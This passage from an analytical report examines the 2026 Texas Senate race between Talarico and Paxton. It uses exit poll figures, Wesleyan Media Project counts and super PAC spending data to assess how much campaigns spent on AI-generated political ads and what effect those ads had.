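The national mood hurt Republicans generally. In September, *Trump's first major midterm money move* (Boak, 2026) reported that disapproval of Trump over the economy and the Iran war was a problem for many Republican candidates, and that voters usually turn against the president's party in midterms. CNN's Texas exit poll fits this account.

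| Group in the exit poll | Share of voters | Talarico | Paxton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve of Trump's performance | 40% | 5% | 93% |
| Disapprove of Trump's performance | 59% | 89% | 9% |
| Voted for Trump in 2024 | 47% | 11% | 86% |
| Did not vote in 2024 | 8% | 81% | 16% |
| Independents | 29% | 64% | 33% |
| Latino voters | 24% | 68% | 30% |
| White born-again or evangelical Christians | 20% | 17% | 80% |

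People who voted for Trump in 2024 and then chose Talarico made up about 5 per cent of the electorate. Each of them took a vote from Paxton and gave one to Talarico, so together they could account for about 10 of the 12 points between the candidates. This is a rough calculation from a survey, but it suggests that the Republican ads failed to hold these voters. They may have disliked Paxton, been unhappy with Trump, liked Talarico, or some combination of these, and the calculation doesn't show which. Latino voters had divided almost evenly between the parties in 2024, so their support for Talarico was another large change.

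Talarico's religious language may have helped him with churchgoers, who were also an obvious audience for "King James". The exit poll is a poor test of this because its published results do not include how often people attended church. They show that four in five white evangelicals voted for Paxton and 17 per cent for Talarico, but that group leaves out Catholics, Black Protestants and members of Talarico's own Presbyterian tradition. Without a comparable figure for an earlier Democratic candidate, it is also unclear whether 17 per cent was better than usual.

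AI ads barely figure in these explanations. Cobler's report does not mention them, and the published exit poll results cover party, ideology, Trump and voters' backgrounds, but not AI or any particular ad. The Republican strategists who spoke to NPR about AI after the midterms did not credit or blame it for the Texas result.

A survey published in October suggests why the result shows little sign of a backlash. Greenwood (2026), in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, reported that 95 per cent of likely voters told the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants that it was unacceptable to make an AI video of an opponent saying something they never said. Paxton's campaign had done that, and more than 4.2 million Texans voted for him. Unless Texans differ greatly from other Americans, most of his voters disapproved of such videos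 or had never seen his, and other things mattered more to them.

### How researchers counted AI ads

The most widely reported figures on AI ads nationwide come from the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group at Wesleyan University in Connecticut that tracks political advertising. Its researchers look for AI ads mentioned in the news, search for ads with AI disclaimers and watch for AI imagery in the ads they already track. They also use reports from AdImpact, a company that monitors political ads. According to the project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), the spending on each ad is AdImpact's estimate, and the count covers broadcast television, connected-TV streaming and digital advertising.

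The totals rose quickly. The May figures come from Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) and the September release.

| Date of count | AI ads found | Estimated spending | Republican share | Ads without an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | $19.7 million | Majority, by a smaller margin than in September | Not given |
| 4 September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 80% of ads, 83% of spending | 69% |
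| 11 October | 220 | More than $137 million | 81% of ads, 88% of spending | 73% |

These sums are what sponsors paid to show the ads, not to make them. A video that a campaign posts to its own account adds little or nothing to the total, however many people watch it. The figures also cover much more than deepfakes, so campaigns did not spend the full $137 million on fake videos of their opponents. Travis Ridout, a co-director of the project, spoke to Rogelberg (2026) for *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, which explains that AI may supply anything from stock footage of a handshake to the likeness of a candidate.

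The true total for all uses of AI is almost certainly higher. Michael Franz, another co-director of the Wesleyan Media Project, said that the researchers catch obvious deepfakes but "miss less obvious uses of AI". The method probably also understates how many AI ads lack a disclaimer, because disclaimers help researchers find AI ads and unlabeled ones are more likely to be missed. In September, unlabeled ads made up a larger share of the spending (78 per cent) than of the ads, so the ads with more money behind them were less likely to disclose AI.

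Republicans' share could be somewhat inflated if Democrats used AI in less noticeable ways, such as cleaning up a picture. That is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since Democrats paid for only 12 per cent of the ads in the October count. Republicans' greater spending on ads of every kind does not fully explain it either. From 28 September to 11 October, pro-Republican advertisers accounted for about 58 per cent of the two sides' spending in US Senate races, far below their 88 per cent of AI spending, though the two figures cover different periods and offices.

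Ridout attributed it to Republicans' more favourable view of AI. He said Trump and other party leaders had promoted the industry's expansion, so Republican voters were more likely to accept AI ads or not to mind them. However, Rogelberg cites a Gallup poll in which 63 per cent of Republicans opposed building data centers in their area, compared with 75 per cent of Democrats.

The project had identified less than $50,000 of spending on AI ads in the 2024 campaign. The increase is so large that it must be mostly real. The comparison may exaggerate it, though, because the project described its AI count as a new line of analysis in May 2026, and by then reporters were also looking for such ads.

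### From $137 million to $187 million

A higher figure appeared after the election. Deck (2026) reported it on 12 November in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, a short item for the journalism site Nieman Lab, and credited it to Loreben Tuquero at Poynter, the journalism institute that owns PolitiFact.

Deck does not name the source of the number, but it is probably a later version of Wesleyan's count. The item puts the spending at more than 3,000 times the 2024 amount, which fits Wesleyan's figure of less than $50,000 for that year. If so, the two totals differ mainly in the period they cover, because the October count stopped on 11 October, more than three weeks before the election. The extra $50 million could include new ads, more airtime for old ones and earlier ads that the researchers identified after the October count, so the totals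 do not show that campaigns spent exactly $50 million on AI ads in the final weeks.

Deck also says that Republican-affiliated groups made 90 per cent of the ads, but this figure looks like their share of spending. In October Republicans had 81 per cent of the ads. Even if Democrats added none, Republicans would have had to add about 200 to reach 90 per cent, nearly doubling the national total. Their share of spending was already 88 per cent and could easily have risen to 90.

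### How much of the money went to Texas

Total spending on AI ads in the Texas Senate race is unknown. The published summaries of the Wesleyan count do not break spending down by contest. Rogelberg uses "King James" as an example of an AI ad in an expensive race but does not say what it cost. Other spending figures set some limits on the total.

Fortune reported on 8 September that pro-Paxton groups had spent less than $3 million on ads since the May runoff, compared with nearly $30 million by Talarico and his allies. If the pro-Paxton total includes Citizens for Sanity's six-figure purchase, the dress ad accounted for at least 3 per cent of it, and possibly much more. A small group could stand out in June partly because so few others were buying ads against Talarico.

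By the time "King James" came out, that was no longer true. Between 8 and 27 September, outside groups paid for 82.5 per cent of the advertising in the race. The Wesleyan Media Project found that Paxton spent "almost no money on ads", apart from about $800,000 coordinated with the Republican Party. Even if all of that had gone to "King James", it would have been less than 1 per cent of the $112 million that both sides spent in those weeks. The campaign could have bought more airtime later, but it did not launch its best-known AI ad with a large television purchase. Most people who heard of the ad in September probably heard of it through social media or the news.

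Super PACs supplied the largest sums. By October, AdImpact had tracked about $239 million in pro-Paxton spending, including nearly $149 million from Texas PAC. Texas PAC's share alone was more than the Wesleyan researchers had found for AI ads in the whole country. Elon Musk gave $158 million to the Senate Leadership Fund, a super PAC that passed an equivalent sum to Texas PAC. Some of Texas PAC's ads may have used AI without anyone noticing, but a narrator was enough for its best-documented attack, the false claim about taxpayer-funded surgery.

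MAGA Inc., the super PAC associated with Trump, disclosed a $10 million purchase of television and digital ads on 5 September, just before "King James" appeared. It was the group's first significant spending on a major general election contest in 2026. Senate Republican leaders had asked Trump's political team to use some of the group's more than $400 million to help Paxton. Boak describes two ads about taxes. They claimed that Paxton would give tax breaks to first-time homebuyers and families with children, and portrayed Talarico as wanting broad tax increases, although he had favoured higher taxes on wealthier households. Talarico's spokesman replied that Talarico had voted for the largest property tax cut in Texas history.

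Boak's report gives no indication that either ad used AI, though they could still contain a few seconds of generated footage. The $10 million did not pay for "King James", a separate ad from Paxton's own campaign. MAGA Inc. eventually spent about $40 million on the race, and it is unclear whether any of the later money paid for AI ads.
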